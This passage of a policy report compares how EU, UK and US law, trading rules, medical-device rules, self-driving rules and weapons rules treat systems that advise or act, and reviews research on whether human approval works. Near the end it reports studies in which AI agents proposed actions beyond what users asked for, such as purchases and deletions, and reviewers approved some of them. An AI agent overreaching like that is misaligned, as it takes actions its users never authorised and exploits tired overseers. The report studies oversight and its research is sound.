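Members of the European Parliament have proposed more than 1,000 amendments, according to GDPR-OMNIBUS's *Data Privacy Ranking*, a campaign website that scores members on how well they protect privacy. Amendments from individual members differ widely and do not commit Parliament as a whole. The Council's next step is to negotiate with Parliament and the Commission. The current Article 22 and the SCHUFA judgment continue to apply until the three agree on a text and it takes effect.

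### The UK, California and Colorado

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced its version of Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, which have applied since February 5, 2026. A decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it, and significant if it has a legal or similarly significant effect. This test is close to the EU's, and it writes into law the regulators' guidance that token human review does not count as meaningful. Ministers can make regulations that specify what does or does not count.

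The trigger has quite different consequences in the EU and the UK. In the EU, a firm needs one of three exceptions before it can make such a decision. In the UK, it may generally go ahead if it informs people about the decision and lets them comment, obtain human intervention and contest it. The UK keeps the stricter approach mainly for sensitive data. A British shop can therefore let its system refuse refunds without showing that this is necessary, but it must still have a person intervene if a customer asks.

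The UK text also deals indirectly with scores. Anyone assessing whether human involvement was meaningful must consider, among other things, how far profiling led to the decision. This requirement may cover the clerk with the score of 37. But the assessment concerns the firm that makes the final decision, and the SCHUFA judgment, which came after Brexit, does not bind UK courts.

California's privacy regulator finalised rules on "automated decisionmaking technology" in July 2025, and businesses must comply with them from January 1, 2027. The rules cover technology that processes personal information and replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, meaning that a business uses the output to decide without human involvement. To count as involved, a person must know how to interpret the output, review it together with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the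 decision.

An earlier draft of the Californian rules also covered technology that substantially facilitates a human's decision, but the regulator dropped this. The final test for coverage is therefore close to Schuett's definition. The rules apply only to significant decisions about finance and lending, housing, education, work and healthcare. They do not cover the shop's refund system, but they probably cover a system that suspends drivers, since they include the suspension of independent contractors. Where the rules apply, a business must notify people before it uses the technology, and people can ask how it works and, with some exceptions, opt out.

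Colorado's 2024 AI law has a much wider trigger. It covers AI systems that make a "consequential decision" or are a substantial factor in making one. A substantial factor is something an AI system generates that assists in making the decision and can alter its outcome. A recommendation that a loan officer carefully considers and occasionally rejects would meet that test. The legislature later postponed the law's start from February to June 30, 2026. The 2024 wording is useful as an example of how to draft a trigger, but less so as a guide to what Colorado businesses must do today.

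| Law | What triggers it | Does genuine human review avoid it? |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | A solely automated decision with a legal or similarly significant effect | Usually, but a score on which the reviewer draws strongly can be a decision in its own right |
| UK GDPR, Articles 22A to 22D | A decision with such an effect and no meaningful human involvement | Yes |
| California's rules | Technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decisions on listed subjects | Yes |
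| Colorado's 2024 text | AI that makes a consequential decision or is a substantial factor in it | No |

A wide trigger like Colorado's avoids arguments about whether an employee really considered a case, but it also removes a reason to employ a human reviewer. If a lender has the same duties whether or not a loan officer reads the file, the law gives it no incentive to pay for the reading. The other three laws do provide that incentive, but applying them requires finding out what reviewers actually do.

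### The AI Act

The EU's AI Act can apply whether or not a human is involved in a decision. Its definition of an AI system mentions autonomy, but the outputs it lists include recommendations as well as predictions, content and decisions, so both versions of the shop's refund model can qualify.

The heavier duties depend mainly on what a system is used for. An annex to the Act lists high-risk uses, including selecting job applicants, assessing creditworthiness, deciding admission to education or eligibility for public benefits, and several tasks in policing and migration. Safety components of certain regulated products, such as machinery and medical devices, form a separate high-risk group. Refunds are not on the list, so the shop's system doesn't become high-risk just because it acts without a human.

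Under the AI Act, an AI system that assesses creditworthiness is high-risk because of its purpose, so nobody needs to establish how strongly each bank draws on the result, as they do under SCHUFA. But the Act applies only to systems that meet its definition of AI, and the Commission's guidelines exclude some systems based on logistic regression, which companies have long used to calculate credit scores. A simple score could therefore fall outside the AI Act and still be an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR.

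Something like the distinction between advising and deciding returns in Article 6(3), which exempts some systems with a listed use from the high-risk category. A system is exempt if it poses no significant risk of harm, for instance because it does not materially influence the outcome of a decision. The Act names four such cases. The system may

- perform a narrow procedural task, such as sorting incoming documents into categories;
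- improve the result of work a human has already completed, such as the wording of a finished letter;
- detect where past decisions depart from a pattern, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews it; or
- perform a preparatory task for an assessment, such as translating the documents in a file.

Whether a system is high-risk depends on its influence on the decision, not on who makes or executes it. An advisory system is not exempt if its recommendations materially influence the decision, and one that profiles people is never exempt. Software that ranks job applicants by suitability therefore remains high-risk even if a recruiter reads every application carefully.

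The exemption for preparatory tasks is the riskiest of the four, because a summary that leaves out a customer's photographs or a claimant's medical certificate can shape a decision that a human makes in good faith. The provider, which is the company that develops the system or has it developed, decides for itself whether an exemption applies and must document its reasons. The Act required the Commission to publish guidelines by February 2026 with practical examples of systems that are and aren't high-risk, but the Commission missed the deadline.

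Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. Depending on what is appropriate and proportionate, they must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, notice when it behaves unexpectedly, interpret its output correctly and remain aware of the tendency to rely on it too much. The people overseeing the system must also be able to disregard or reverse its output, and to halt it safely with a stop button or something similar. A separate provision requires the organisation that uses the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

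These duties correspond closely to understanding and control, the two halves of assurance. Article 14 also requires oversight measures to match the system's risks, level of autonomy and context of use. An AI system that rejects job applicants by itself would need stronger measures than one that only makes recommendations. Schuett's element could play roughly this role in a law whose scope depends on something else.

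But Article 14 generally lets a high-risk system act without a person approving each decision, as long as people can follow what it does and step in. The main exception is for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although EU or national law can waive this requirement for the police and border authorities where it would be disproportionate.

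The AI Act and Article 22 can therefore lead to different results for the same system. An employer might buy hiring software with excellent monitoring and a working stop button, and let it reject applicants automatically. This oversight could satisfy Article 14, but the rejections would still breach Article 22 unless an exception applied. If a recruiter then considered every application properly, the rejections might fall outside Article 22, but the software would remain high-risk. The AI Act would entitle rejected applicants to an explanation of the system's role in the decision, even though a human made it.

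Most of this does not apply yet. The high-risk duties were to begin in August 2026, but an amendment postponed them, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They will apply from December 2, 2027 to the uses listed in the annex, such as hiring and credit, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in regulated products. Until December 2027, a European job applicant whom software rejects without human involvement can rely on Article 22 of the GDPR but not on Article 14 of the AI Act.

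## How do finance, medicine, transport and defence regulate systems that act?

Finance, medicine, transport and defence have their own rules for systems that act, and each field sets a different boundary between advising and acting. Article 22 of the GDPR is little help when a trading program sends a faulty order, a car fails to brake for a cyclist or a missile locks on to the wrong vehicle.

### Finance: software that sets part of an order

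MiFID II, the EU's main law on investment markets, defines algorithmic trading as trading in which a computer algorithm automatically sets individual parameters of orders, with "limited or no human intervention". These parameters include whether to place an order, its timing, price and quantity, and how to manage it afterwards. The definition excludes systems that only send orders to an exchange, confirm them, process completed trades, or handle orders without setting any parameter.

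EU rules on algorithmic trading cover systems that trade with "limited or no human intervention". According to the *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), a non-binding document from ESMA, the EU's financial markets regulator, this can include firms where a trader must authorise every order before it goes out, because an algorithm has still determined the price or the quantity. A firm is outside the definition only if people determine all the parameters. A supplementary EU regulation supports ESMA's view. Under the British version, reproduced in Better Regulation's *Article 18 Algorithmic trading*, a system has no or limited human intervention if it makes decisions at any one of the stages of initiating, generating, routing or executing orders.

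Under EU rules, an algorithm that only tells a trader about an investment opportunity is not algorithmic trading, provided the execution isn't algorithmic either. The EU therefore draws its line between levels 4 and 5 on the ten-level scale of automation, while Schuett's definition seems to draw it between levels 5 and 6. If the shop's refund system were a trading system, the rules would still cover it even if an employee approved each refusal. A trader who copies a suggested price and quantity by hand is a harder case, much like the clerk who had to act on a score of 37.

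The definition is very broad. It includes software that splits a large order into smaller ones, as Knight Capital's router did, even if a customer has decided what to buy. ESMA notes that professional trading without computer algorithms is now the exception. A definition that covers nearly a whole industry risks being over-inclusive under Schuett's requirements. The EU reduces that risk by adjusting many of the duties to the size and complexity of a firm's business. It also exempts algorithms from the testing duties if they only choose investments and people execute the orders by non-automated means, though firms that use such algorithms are still under the rules.

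The duties themselves are in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), usually called RTS 6. The main ones are:

- Testing. The firm tests an algorithm away from live trading, and someone designated by senior management authorises its use. Once a year, the firm also checks that its systems can cope with twice the highest volume of messages and trades of the previous six months.
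- Limits. The system automatically blocks orders whose price, value or volume is outside a set range. A separate control counts how often a trading strategy has run and disables the system after a set number of repetitions, until a designated employee switches it back on.
- Monitoring. The trader in charge and an independent risk team watch the trading in real time, with alerts that reach them within five seconds of an event.
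- Stopping. The firm must be able to cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders immediately, on every exchange it uses. RTS 6 calls this "kill functionality". The firm must also know which algorithm, trader or client is responsible for each order.

In the loss formula, alerts help with detection, kill functionality helps with stopping, and limits reduce how much a system can lose in the meantime. Knight's router lacked a limit on repetitions. Kill functionality would have helped Knight less, because it cancels only waiting orders and cannot reverse completed trades.

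A trading firm that buys its software has the same duties as one that writes its own. ESMA expects the buyer to be able to suspend an algorithm without the supplier's consent or help. A trading firm that had to wait until Monday for its supplier's support desk, as the refund shop did, would not meet that expectation.

The AI Act does not currently treat AI trading systems as high-risk, so the main rules for them are still older ones such as RTS 6, which does not mention AI. ESMA recommends that firms consider retesting a system after retraining a machine learning component. It also warns that many small adjustments can add up to a significant change that nobody has tested.

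### Citigroup's $444 billion mistake

One of the best-documented failures under these EU trading rules, which the UK kept after Brexit, began with a human error. On May 2, 2022, a trader at Citigroup's London trading company meant to sell a basket of shares worth $58 million but created one worth $444 billion. According to the FCA, the UK's financial conduct regulator, Citi's controls blocked $255 billion of this, but the other $189 billion went to an algorithm designed to sell it in portions over the rest of the day. The algorithm sold $1.4 billion before the trader cancelled the order, and some European share indices fell sharply for a few minutes.

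The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2024), from the Bank of England's supervisor of large financial firms, gives a slightly higher figure of $196 billion for the orders that reached the algorithm and explains how they got there. The trader's software displayed 711 alerts in a single pop-up window that showed only 18 lines at a time. Sixty-five were hard blocks, which a trader cannot override. The rest were soft blocks, and the trader could dismiss them all without scrolling down to read them. In London, Citi had no hard block on the total value of a basket, although its New York desk had one.

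The monitoring failed as well. One team's system filtered out 226 of 234 alerts about suspended orders. Another team was covering for colleagues on leave and did not react to 284 alerts about orders above the size limit. The trader discovered the mistake about 15 minutes after making it.

Citi had humans to decide, confirm and monitor, but none of them stopped the order before it reached the market. A simple limit on the basket's value would have stopped it. The ability to cancel helped a great deal, since the algorithm had sold less than 1% of the shares it received. The two regulators fined Citi a total of £61.6 million. The Prudential Regulation Authority's fine was its first enforcement action under its algorithmic trading rules, according to 11KBW (2024), the chambers of a barrister who advised it.

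ESMA's 2026 briefing draws partly on a review carried out after the 2022 flash crash in Nordic markets, and much of its advice would have helped Citi. ESMA wants hard blocks that traders cannot override alone, and limits that apply to a whole order as well as to the pieces an algorithm splits it into. It also recommends that overriding a soft block take some effort, such as entering the order again.

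Trading firms seem to be better at limiting their algorithms than at understanding them. The FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) examined ten firms that trade with their own money and found that all had adequate controls on orders before they went out. But in some firms the compliance staff knew too little about the technology to challenge the traders, and some firms that used other companies' algorithms did not properly understand how those had been developed. The FCA's *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025) disclosed that the regulator had asked two of the ten to attest formally that they were making progress. Ten firms are a small sample, and controls that are adequate on paper may still fail to catch a mistaken order.

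### Medicine: advice that a doctor can check

A trading firm can fall under the EU's rules without understanding its algorithm any less than before. American medical law, by contrast, makes understanding part of the test. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software for diagnosing or treating disease as a medical device, but Congress exempted some decision-support software in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) is the agency's current guidance on the exemption. Software must meet four criteria to qualify:

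1. It does not acquire, process or analyse medical images, signals from diagnostic tests, or patterns and signals from sensors.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's symptoms or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports health professionals or gives them recommendations about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
4. It enables them to review the basis of its recommendations independently, so that they are not meant to rely primarily on those recommendations.

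Software that treats a patient without a professional's decision cannot meet the last two criteria. An automatic insulin pump would also fail the first, because it works from continuous glucose readings. Many advisory systems also fail at least one criterion. C-Path, the cancer pathology program, only offered a prognosis, but it would count as a device if a company sold it to hospitals, because it analysed images of tissue. Software that advises patients instead of professionals also remains a device, although the FDA chooses not to enforce its requirements for some low-risk products. The exemption treats a doctor's judgement as a safeguard but not a patient's, so it avoids one weakness of Schuett's element, which counts anyone who makes the final decision.

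Depending on the risk, companies may need FDA clearance or approval before they sell software that counts as a medical device. To qualify for the exemption, companies have to give doctors enough information to judge the software's advice. The FDA (2026) recommends a plain-language account of how the software reaches recommendations, what data its developers used and how it performed in clinical studies. It also recommends that the software point out what is unknown about the individual patient, such as missing or corrupted data. A hospital could then see, for instance, that a company had tested its product mainly on patients much younger than the hospital's.

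The FDA accepts a summary of the software's general method, including machine learning, "regardless of the complexity of the software". A doctor may therefore know how a model was built and how often it was right in trials without knowing why it recommends a particular drug for a particular patient. The FDA says doctors will find it helpful to see how the logic applied to that patient, but its recommendations are not binding, and companies may meet the fourth criterion in other ways.

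Time matters as much as information. The FDA does not think that software for critical, urgent decisions can meet the fourth criterion, because a doctor is unlikely to have time to review the basis of its advice. It also cites automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated suggestions, which it says increases when people have to act quickly. Whether people had enough time also mattered on the flight deck of the 737 MAX. But this is a vague legal test, because, as National Law Review points out, "time-critical" could describe many situations in health care.

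The borderline case is software that makes only one recommendation, which looks more like an instruction than a ranked list that leaves the doctor a choice. The FDA still says that software giving a specific output or directive fails the third criterion. Under the 2026 guidance, though, it does not intend to enforce its device requirements if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets all the other criteria. One example is software that predicts a patient's risk of future heart problems from their weight, smoking history, blood pressure and a blood test. The FDA would still regulate the same software if it predicted the risk for the next 24 hours, even though the doctor would make the final decision in both cases.

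The FDA arrived at this position after a long dispute. Its previous guidance, from September 2022, had "set a dismal record for pushback", according to McCarty's *FDA reissues controversial CDS final guidance* (2026). The agency replaced it on January 6, 2026 (Cooley, *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice*, 2026), and issued another version on January 29. The FDA allows single recommendations only by choosing not to enforce the law, so it could withdraw that allowance without asking Congress.

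It is hard to tell how well the exemption protects patients, because there is no complete public list of exempt software. Companies generally judge for themselves whether they qualify, and exempt software does not go through the FDA's review. The fourth criterion depends on what the software is intended to let doctors do, not on how they use it. This gives companies more certainty than the SCHUFA judgment, under which a scoring company's duties depend on how its customers use its scores. But it also means that software stays exempt even if doctors accept every recommendation without reading it.

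### Road vehicles: who is watching the road

Road safety law has traditionally relied on the driver. Standard J3016, from the engineering association SAE International, divides driving automation into six levels according to how much of the driver's role the machine takes over.

At level 0, the driver does all the driving, perhaps with help from warnings or emergency braking. At level 1, the car can either steer or control its speed, and at level 2 it can do both. The driver must still watch the road and respond to whatever the car misses. At level 3, the car does all the driving under certain conditions, such as a traffic jam on a motorway, and the person in the driver's seat must take over when the car signals them to. A level 4 car can bring itself to a safe stop if nobody responds, and a level 5 car can drive anywhere a human could.

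Responsibility changes most between levels 2 and 3. A level 2 car may steer, brake and change lanes for an hour without the driver touching anything, but the driver is supposed to supervise throughout. At level 3, the driver may look away until the car signals them to take over. The levels describe the role the manufacturer designed for the driver, not how well the car drives. Tesla's most advanced driver assistance, "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)", is level 2 however rarely it makes a mistake, because the driver has to supervise it.

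J3016 is a technical standard, but the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets a similar legal threshold in Great Britain. Under the Act, a vehicle travels autonomously if its equipment controls it and no individual is monitoring the vehicle or its surroundings "with a view to immediate intervention" in the driving. To pass the self-driving test, a vehicle must be designed to travel autonomously and be capable of doing so safely and legally.

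The borderline case is a taxi with nobody in the driver's seat and an employee watching its cameras from an office. If the employee is there to brake as soon as something goes wrong, the taxi is not travelling autonomously under the Act. If the employee only responds to the taxi's requests for a route round an obstacle, such as a lorry, it probably is travelling autonomously. Because the distinction depends on the employee's job, and both taxis could run the same software and behave identically on the same street, a regulator would need to know how many taxis each employee watches and whether the video arrives in time to be useful.

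Reed and colleagues observe that regulation of self-driving vehicles tends to concentrate on testing and certification before use, and describe part of the British scheme as effectively a driving test for vehicles. The British government must set safety principles that aim for at least the standard of a careful and competent human driver. Each authorised vehicle needs a company, the "authorised self-driving entity", that is responsible for how it drives. A licensed operator must oversee any journey that needs no person in charge.

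While an authorised feature is driving, the person in charge of the car is generally immune from prosecution for how it drives, including for speeding. They remain responsible for things such as insurance. If the car signals them to take over, it must give them enough time to do so, and the immunity ends when that time runs out. The Act moves responsibility away from a person who no longer controls the car, which partly restores the link between responsibility and control that autonomy weakens.

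The main authorisation scheme has no track record yet. In June 2025, the government said it planned to bring the full Act into force in the second half of 2027 and would allow small commercial pilots of self-driving taxis and buses from spring 2026 under separate permits.

There is more experience with cars just below the line, such as those using Tesla's Autopilot, another level 2 system. In April 2024, the US road safety regulator NHTSA closed an investigation into Autopilot, having identified at least 13 fatal crashes in which drivers' foreseeable misuse of the system apparently played a part. Judging whether Autopilot was more or less dangerous than ordinary driving would require data on how far people drove with it, but the crashes cast doubt on a legal line that assumes drivers will watch the road because they are supposed to.

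### Weapons: who selects the target

The US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, revised in January 2023, classifies weapon systems by whether they can select targets themselves. A system is autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator, whether or not it uses AI. It is semi-autonomous if it is intended to engage only targets that an operator has selected.

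Operator-supervised systems are autonomous systems designed so that an operator can stop an engagement before it causes unacceptable damage. One example is a ship's gun that automatically shoots down incoming missiles while a sailor watches, ready to switch it off. The gun works much like the veto setting of the refund system. Under the directive, a weapon is no less autonomous because an operator can stop it.

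A homing missile that finds its target only after launch is the borderline case. An operator may fire it at a group of tanks over the horizon, and the missile's sensor then picks out one of them. The directive still treats the missile as semi-autonomous if the operator's procedures make it likely that the sensor will find only targets the operator has selected. If the operator fired the same missile into an area where they only hoped to find tanks, it would look much more like an autonomous weapon. The missile's classification therefore depends partly on how soldiers use it, as a taxi's depends on what the remote employee does.

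The directive does not require a person to approve each shot. It requires designers to allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which a commander might do by deciding where and when to activate a weapon. The other requirements give this phrase some content:

- Developers must test hardware and software rigorously and under realistic conditions, including against an adversary who adapts.
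- A weapon must complete its engagements within the time and area that its commander intended. If it cannot, it must stop or ask the operator for further input.
- Trained operators must be able to understand the controls, see what state the system is in, and activate and deactivate it by clear procedures.
- Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons twice, before formal development and before the armed forces receive them.

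The senior review does not apply to semi-autonomous weapons or to operator-supervised ones that defend bases and crewed vehicles against sudden or overwhelming attacks. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive it for urgent military need. The exception for defensive systems is perhaps surprising, since a supervisor has the least time to notice a mistake during an overwhelming attack. But these systems mostly shoot at incoming missiles and aircraft, and the people they protect could die if the system waited for a human decision.

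Outsiders cannot judge how demanding the review is, because the department does not publish a list of the weapons that have gone through it. In its defence act for 2025, Congress ordered regular reports on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons until the end of 2029. The department can also change the directive without new legislation, because it is only department policy.

No international treaty specifically covers autonomous weapons. A group of government experts has discussed them since 2017 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty that restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. The group's draft text describes a lethal autonomous weapon in terms close to the directive's, as one that can select and engage a target without a human intervening in those tasks. The group's mandate was to agree on the elements of a possible agreement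 in time for a review conference in November 2026, but it works by consensus, so a single country can block a result. In November 2025, the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee voted 156 to 5 for a resolution urging the group to finish its work. The United States and Russia were among the five against. An agreement without the leading military powers would do little to restrain the weapons most likely to matter.

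### What replaces the human decision

| Field | What brings a system under the rules for acting | Is it enough that a person can step in? | What the rules demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU trading | Software determines at least one parameter of an order | No, and neither is approval of each order | Tests, automatic limits, real-time alerts and the ability to cancel all waiting orders |
| US medical software | It fails any of the four criteria, for example because a doctor cannot review the basis of its advice | No | Often the FDA's clearance or approval before sale |
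| British road vehicles | The vehicle drives itself and nobody is monitoring it in order to intervene immediately | Yes, if the person is monitoring it for that purpose | Authorisation, and a company that answers for the driving |
| US weapons | The weapon can select and engage targets once activated | No, though some supervised defensive weapons skip the senior review | Realistic tests, limits on time and area, and usually approval by senior officials |

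The fields disagree most about a system that acts unless somebody stops it. Under the directive, a weapon like this is autonomous. Under the British Act, a car like this is not, as long as someone is watching and ready to intervene. EU trading rules are the broadest, covering an algorithm even if it waits for a trader's approval. These differences partly reflect how the law treats systems that fall outside each definition. Most of the automatic controls do not apply to an order outside the trading rules, while a car outside the self-driving scheme still has a driver who is liable for its mistakes. A narrow definition of acting therefore leaves a smaller gap in road law than it would in finance, provided the driver can actually monitor the car and intervene.

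Once a system is covered, none of the four regimes generally requires a person to decide each case. Instead, people exercise judgement earlier, when they test the system, authorise it and set its limits. Finance has the most specific rules for systems that are already running. RTS 6 requires alerts within five seconds and the ability to cancel all orders at once. It can be this specific because an oversized order is easy to define and a computer can recognise it immediately.

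This also makes the rules hard to transfer. Reed and colleagues warn that it is difficult to draw general conclusions from the regulation of machines such as self-driving cars, because each set of rules is specific to one activity. An examiner can test a car on roads, and a trading firm can simulate a busy day on the market, but it is harder to devise such a test for an AI agent with no single use. Some rules do not depend on the activity, such as a cap on repeated actions or the right to switch off software without its supplier's consent, and the refund shop could adopt both now.

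## Does human approval restore understanding and control?

Many rules are lighter for a system that advises than for one that acts, because a person decides whether to follow the advice. This makes sense only if the person changes some outcomes, mostly for the better. In many experiments, people failed to do this. They accepted bad advice, rejected good advice, and paid less attention as requests piled up. But human review helps in some settings, and how well it works depends largely on how an organisation arranges it.

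### What a reviewer needs

Suppose the refund shop has an employee approve every payment its model recommends. To stop a wrong payment, she needs to see the customer's message, the photographs and the delivery record as well as the recommendation. She also needs the competence to judge them, the time to read them, the authority to reject the payment, and a reason to do so. If the shop pays her a bonus for keeping the queue short and makes her justify every rejection in writing, she may approve a wrong payment even when she has the knowledge, time and authority to stop it.

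*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) reduces the requirements to four. People oversee a system effectively if and only if they have causal power (they can change what happens), epistemic access (they know enough about the situation), self-control (they can direct their own attention and actions) and fitting intentions (they want to do the job). More of one cannot make up for the lack of another. For example, a detailed explanation of a model's reasoning does not help an employee oversee the model if they are not allowed to overrule it. How much of each a reviewer needs depends on the context, so a quick look may be enough to approve a €5 voucher but not a mortgage.

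Legal tests of human involvement focus on authority, competence and information, which an employer can document. An overseer's attention and motives are harder for outsiders to check. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) concedes that designers may not be able to prevent bad oversight by people with conflicting interests, but suggests that overseers are more likely to have good intentions if their work is satisfying.

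### Automation bias

The FDA's concern about automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated suggestions, applies well beyond medicine. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) describes two forms of this bias. People make omission errors when they fail to act because the system raised no alarm, and commission errors when they follow its wrong advice. An employee who misses a forged receipt because the model did not flag it makes an omission error.

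Expertise only partly protects people from following wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms alongside suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated only 19.8% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was wrong, compared with 79.7% when it was right. Very experienced radiologists fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. All of them could see the image and were free to disagree. A hospital would presumably not keep a product that was wrong 30% of the time, so the figures do not predict what happens in practice, but they do show that competence and the authority to disagree are not enough to ensure that a reviewer catches the AI's errors.

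Deferring to a machine is often sensible. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated diagnosis study of 223 health professionals in which correct AI advice greatly improved decisions, while wrong advice made them less accurate than decisions made without advice. Reviewers therefore need to know when to defer, and they can't learn that from a general instruction to be sceptical.

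Small details of the screen also affect how well people check an AI's work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked AI suggestions while annotating data. They corrected fewer errors when a correction took extra effort, and people with a favourable attitude to AI also corrected fewer. If staff can approve a refund with one click but must fill in a form to reject it, the shop is encouraging them to approve.

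Green reports that automation bias persists even after training and explicit instructions to verify the system's output. This is a problem for the EU's AI Act, under which overseers are meant to remain aware of the bias. If Green is right, staff whose employer has trained them to recognise the bias could still follow wrong advice. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) examines the legal implications of naming a psychological bias in a statute.

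### Loss of attention and skill

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) described a related problem in *Ironies of Automation*, which considered industrial plants where a computer runs the process and a human watches, ready to take over. She argued that automation removes the easy parts of the operator's job and makes the remaining parts harder.

Bainbridge cites research showing that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Making the operator keep a log does not solve this, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

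Taking over is difficult because skills fade without practice, and people who have never done the job by hand may not acquire them at all. Bainbridge worried that the automated plants of her day were relying on former manual operators, whose successors would lack their experience. At the refund shop, an employee who handled refunds for five years before the shop adopted the model may recognise a dishonest claim that someone who has only approved the model's recommendations would miss. The review would then get worse each year, even if the software and written procedure stayed the same.

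Bainbridge also questioned whether it makes sense for people to check a computer's decisions if the owner installed it because it decides better than they do. She called this "an impossible task", since the human can judge only whether the decisions look acceptable. Her objection is strongest when the person and the computer have the same information. If an employee can telephone the customer and the computer can't, the employee may catch errors the computer makes for lack of information, even if it is otherwise the better judge.

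### When requests come in hundreds

AI agents make these problems worse because they ask for approval often and rarely propose anything dangerous. In *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) give an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions by OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. Under the manual setting, 720 of these would have interrupted the user for approval. They list fatigue among the reasons users approve commands they don't fully understand. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. They also warn that repeated approval may reflect fatigue and not a settled preference.

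Users of Anthropic's coding agent approve 97% of the individual actions it proposes. To test how often such approval stops dangerous actions, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

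An automated check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%, including 800 that the testers had approved. The testers stopped only six that the check had let through, so adding human approval would have raised the total to 943, or 89.6%, a gain of about half a percentage point. Human approval might have added more if the check had first handled the routine requests and left the testers with a few doubtful ones.

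Anthropic published these figures when it announced that the automated check would become the default, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers also had no project of their own to protect. Anthropic's data from real use show a similar pattern but are weaker evidence. Among sessions that its safety systems flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested. But people who choose manual approval may do different work from people who don't.

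Reviewers did much better in Yan (2026), *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* Yan asked people without a software background to supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or permanently deleting an old timesheet, went beyond what the user had requested. The 34 participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of these overreaching actions, even though they spent only about eight seconds on each request.

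The tasks were too different for a strict comparison. But one likely reason for the gap is that more than a third of Yan's actions were out of bounds, while each of Anthropic's testers saw a single dangerous command among many ordinary ones. People are better at finding problems that come up often, so reviewers may be more likely to miss an error made by a reliable system than one made by an unreliable system.

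Yan let another group of 35 people set rules in advance by choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. They chose "ask" for 81% of their rules, and then approved two-thirds of the excessive actions they were asked about. The share of excessive actions they blocked was about 20 percentage points lower than for people who were asked to approve each action individually. Participants in every group said they felt a high degree of control, so reviewers' feeling of control is a poor measure of how much they have.

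### Disagreement as a sign of real review

Green notes that some official guidance on meaningful oversight treats decisions as solely automated if people agree with the algorithm too often. But people can disagree with it often and still miss the errors that matter.

Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre asked 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to make hiring or lending decisions with advice from an AI that was either fair or discriminatory. The professionals followed the advice in 55% of cases whether or not it was biased. They would have passed a test based on how often humans overrule the AI, but they did not prevent discrimination. In interviews, participants said they put their company's interests ahead of fairness, which suggests that they lacked a reason to disagree with the biased advice.

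Green cites evidence from several US jurisdictions that judges frequently overrode an algorithm's recommendation to release defendants before trial, and often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. By contrast, police in London trusted a facial recognition system too much, judging its matches correct three times as often as they were.

Green collected 41 policy documents on human oversight of government algorithms, 23 of them laws or bills. Some restrict solely automated decisions, some emphasise the official's discretion, and others call for "meaningful" oversight. He concludes that people cannot reliably do what any of these approaches requires, and that the policies give governments false confidence in flawed algorithms. The evidence on human behaviour, some of it from his own experiments, predates today's AI models, and not all of it supports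 his conclusion. He mentions an evaluation of a child welfare tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, in which staff overrode many of the algorithm's errors.

### Whether a person and an AI do better together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments, published between 2020 and mid-2023, that compared people, AI systems and combinations of the two. In more than 95% of the combined systems, a human made the final decision after receiving the AI's input, so the results are mostly about advisory systems. On average, the combinations did better than humans alone by 0.64 standard deviations, a unit that allows comparison between tests with different scoring. They did worse, by 0.23 standard deviations, than the human or the AI alone, whichever was better.

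When the human was better than the AI at the task, the combination beat both by 0.46, but when the AI was better, adding the human reduced performance by 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with two tasks from one experiment. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and people with the AI's advice 69%. In classifying pictures of birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and people with the AI's advice 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when to trust the AI.

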